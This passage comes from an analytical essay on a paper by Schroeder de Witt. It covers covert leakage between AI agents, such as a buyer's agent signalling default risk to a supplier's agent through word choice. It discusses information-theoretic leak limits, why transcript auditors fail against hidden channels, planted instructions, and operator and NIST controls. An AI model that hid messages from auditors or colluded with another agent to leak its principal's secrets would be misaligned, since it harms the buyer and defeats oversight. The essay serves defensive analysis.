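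The conditions are much harder to meet for the buyer's risk of default. A language model can reason about what its partner would find useful, and it is common knowledge that a supplier cares whether it will be paid. Only the capacity condition is left, and it has to cover the whole relationship, not just each message.

Keeping the leak below the entropy isn't safe either. If default is as likely as not, the entropy is 1 bit, and 20 messages at 0.01 bits each leak at most 0.2 bits. That can still raise the accuracy of the supplier's best guess from 50% to 76%. The buyer should use the stricter standard that Schroeder de Witt sets elsewhere in the note, that the channel carry almost no information about the damaging fact.

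### What a limit on leakage still guarantees

A limit on leakage limits how much a receiver can gain, even when the sender is strategic. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) discusses a result known as the Miracle Theorem, which uses a measure called min-capacity. Min-capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which a channel can improve someone's chance of guessing a secret in one try. The theorem shows that no receiver's expected gain can grow by more than that factor, whatever the receiver wants to know. If the min-capacity is 1 bit in total, the gain can at most double.

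That is a real constraint, but it depends on which measure of information the limit uses. A wording that matches the hidden answer 56% of the time raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 56%, a factor of 1.12. Its min-capacity is therefore about 0.16 bits, 16 times the 0.01 bits in the example. An operator that wants this guarantee has to set its limit in min-capacity, the stricter measure.

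The absolute gain can also be large even when the factor is limited. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, a system stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and a program reveals one of them, leaking 10 bits out of 10,000. The chance of guessing the whole list and the chance of knowing somebody's password both grow by a factor of 1,024, but the first remains negligible while the second rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

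The theorem also assumes that wrong guesses bring no loss. Suppose one in ten buyers defaults, and a supplier makes $1,000 on each buyer that pays and loses $9,000 on each that defaults. A supplier that gives everyone credit earns nothing on average, while one that knows who will default can refuse them and earn $900 per buyer, averaged over all buyers. That rise from zero can't be expressed as a factor. And the theorem concerns the receiver's gain, but the buyer cares about its own loss.

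### Motive, better auditors and missing evidence

Agents need a reason to leak, and the fact that would most damage the buyer may not be the one most useful to them. A supplier's agent profits from learning the buyer's price limit, but it may have no use for a director's medical diagnosis. Schroeder de Witt reasons about the worst case, which is normal in security but provides little evidence of how often it happens.

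Still, an agent could acquire a motive if a company rewarded it for closing deals quickly, or if an outsider tampered with its software or planted instructions in its input. Schroeder de Witt accepts that agents with suitable goals wouldn't cause the harm, but doubts that developers can reliably specify such goals, especially when agents must succeed together while keeping information from each other.

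Another objection is that better models also make better auditors. Schroeder de Witt replies that agents gain more from them than auditors do. In particular, an auditor that gets better at reducing the hidden channel's capacity may still not reduce harm, because the agents can use whatever capacity is left to send the most damaging fact.

The reply succeeds against an auditor that relies on reading transcripts, because even a skilled auditor can't find a difference that isn't in the text. It is less convincing as a general forecast. A better auditor can check more of the agents' decisions against the facts, which leaves fewer unexplained choices to carry a signal. It can also use the same common knowledge as the agents. The buyer can ask a copy of the agents' model which facts in the buyer's records would do the most damage, and then keep those facts from any agent that writes to outsiders.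 This wouldn't work for a fact whose importance only the two agents understand.

The case is weakest on evidence, because nobody seems to have shown two agents picking the most damaging fact out of a full record and sending it through a very narrow channel. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which models hide messages and others in which they settle on the same conventions. In the experiments by Dineen et al. and Pandey et al., the researchers chose the secret. A direct test would give the sender a full record and a strict limit on how much it can send, reward the pair for an outcome that depends on one fact, and check which fact gets through.

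A leak that takes a year to deliver one bit spans many sessions, so a test for it must also be long. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* covers 116 papers published up to April 2026 and reports that none of the benchmarks tests threats that build up over several sessions.

### What an operator can limit

An operator or regulator can restrict which agents may talk to each other, what they may say, how long a pair works together, or what they can do with what they learn.

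A list of approved partners keeps the buyer's data away from strangers, but not from the supplier, which has to be on the list. The list does help after a leak, because the buyer at least knows whom to investigate or sue.

Restricted formats limit hidden signals much more in exchanges with one right answer than in bargaining. The buyer should add up the possible leak over the whole relationship, since a limit of 0.01 bits per message allows 1 bit over 100 messages and 10 bits over 1,000.

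Changing partners or clearing agents' memories disrupts codes that depend on experience. Dineen and colleagues conclude that confidentiality depends partly on what partners have learned from each other. But neither step helps if the new agents have the same key or would expect the same code, because the supplier can keep the old messages and combine them with new ones. Either step also deprives the buyer of a partner that remembers how last month's problem was solved.

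Limiting what agents can do with a secret fits the argument best. Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers may have to limit harm even where they can't guarantee that nothing leaks. The buyer could negotiate a contract that fixes payment terms for a year, so the supplier's agent can't demand cash in advance because of a hidden warning. For other decisions, the supplier could agree that a person must approve any change in credit terms and record the reason. These measures work even if nobody finds the signal, but they fail when the disclosure itself is the harm, as with a diagnosis, or when the supplier can quietly use the information elsewhere, such as by declining to renew the contract.

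Schroeder de Witt also wants regulators to consider what agents commonly know and which facts stand out to them, but admits it is unclear what tools could control this. Denying agents access to the few most damaging facts is a more practical first step.

### What current rules cover

No current rule or agent-communication standard appears to deal specifically with messages hidden in agents' wording. Much of the standards work concerns which agents may communicate. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is part of a series on identity, authentication and authorization from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists the same subjects, along with how agents find each other, among those that standards bodies are currently working on.

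The A2A protocol follows this pattern. Red Hat (2025) explains that A2A agents prove their identity in the web request that delivers a message, not in the message itself. In *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) argue that A2A needs better protection for payment details and identity documents. Such protection would help with data an agent sends openly, but a hidden answer about default doesn't look like sensitive data.

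Pillar Security's *Covert Channel Use / Evasion*, an entry in the security company's list of risks, warns about agents that hide data in filenames or network requests. Its advice to restrict messages to approved destinations wouldn't stop a leak to an approved supplier. NIST, NSA and CISA's voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organisations that train or test highly capable agents to monitor for unexpected activity and keep evidence. Its definition of an incident includes significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, which could cover a hidden leak once somebody had found it.

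More specific rules may follow. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page lists security controls for multi-agent systems as planned work, but it had no draft of them when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. (US agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence" since September.) NIST is also taking comments until 18 December on a draft classification of attacks on agents (NIST, 2026).

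The nearest existing rule is a general NIST control on covert channels, which CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces. An organisation using its optional enhancements tests which channels someone could exploit, measures their bandwidth in operation and reduces it to a level the organisation chooses. The control refers to storage and timing channels, and an auditor could reasonably treat a choice of wording as a storage channel. But a bandwidth limit restricts only the rate of a leak, so the buyer's agent could comply with a ceiling of 0.01 bits per message and still take less than a year to reveal the risk of default. To use the control against that leak, the buyer would have to name the facts it most needs to protect and limit the total information leaked about each one over the whole relationship.
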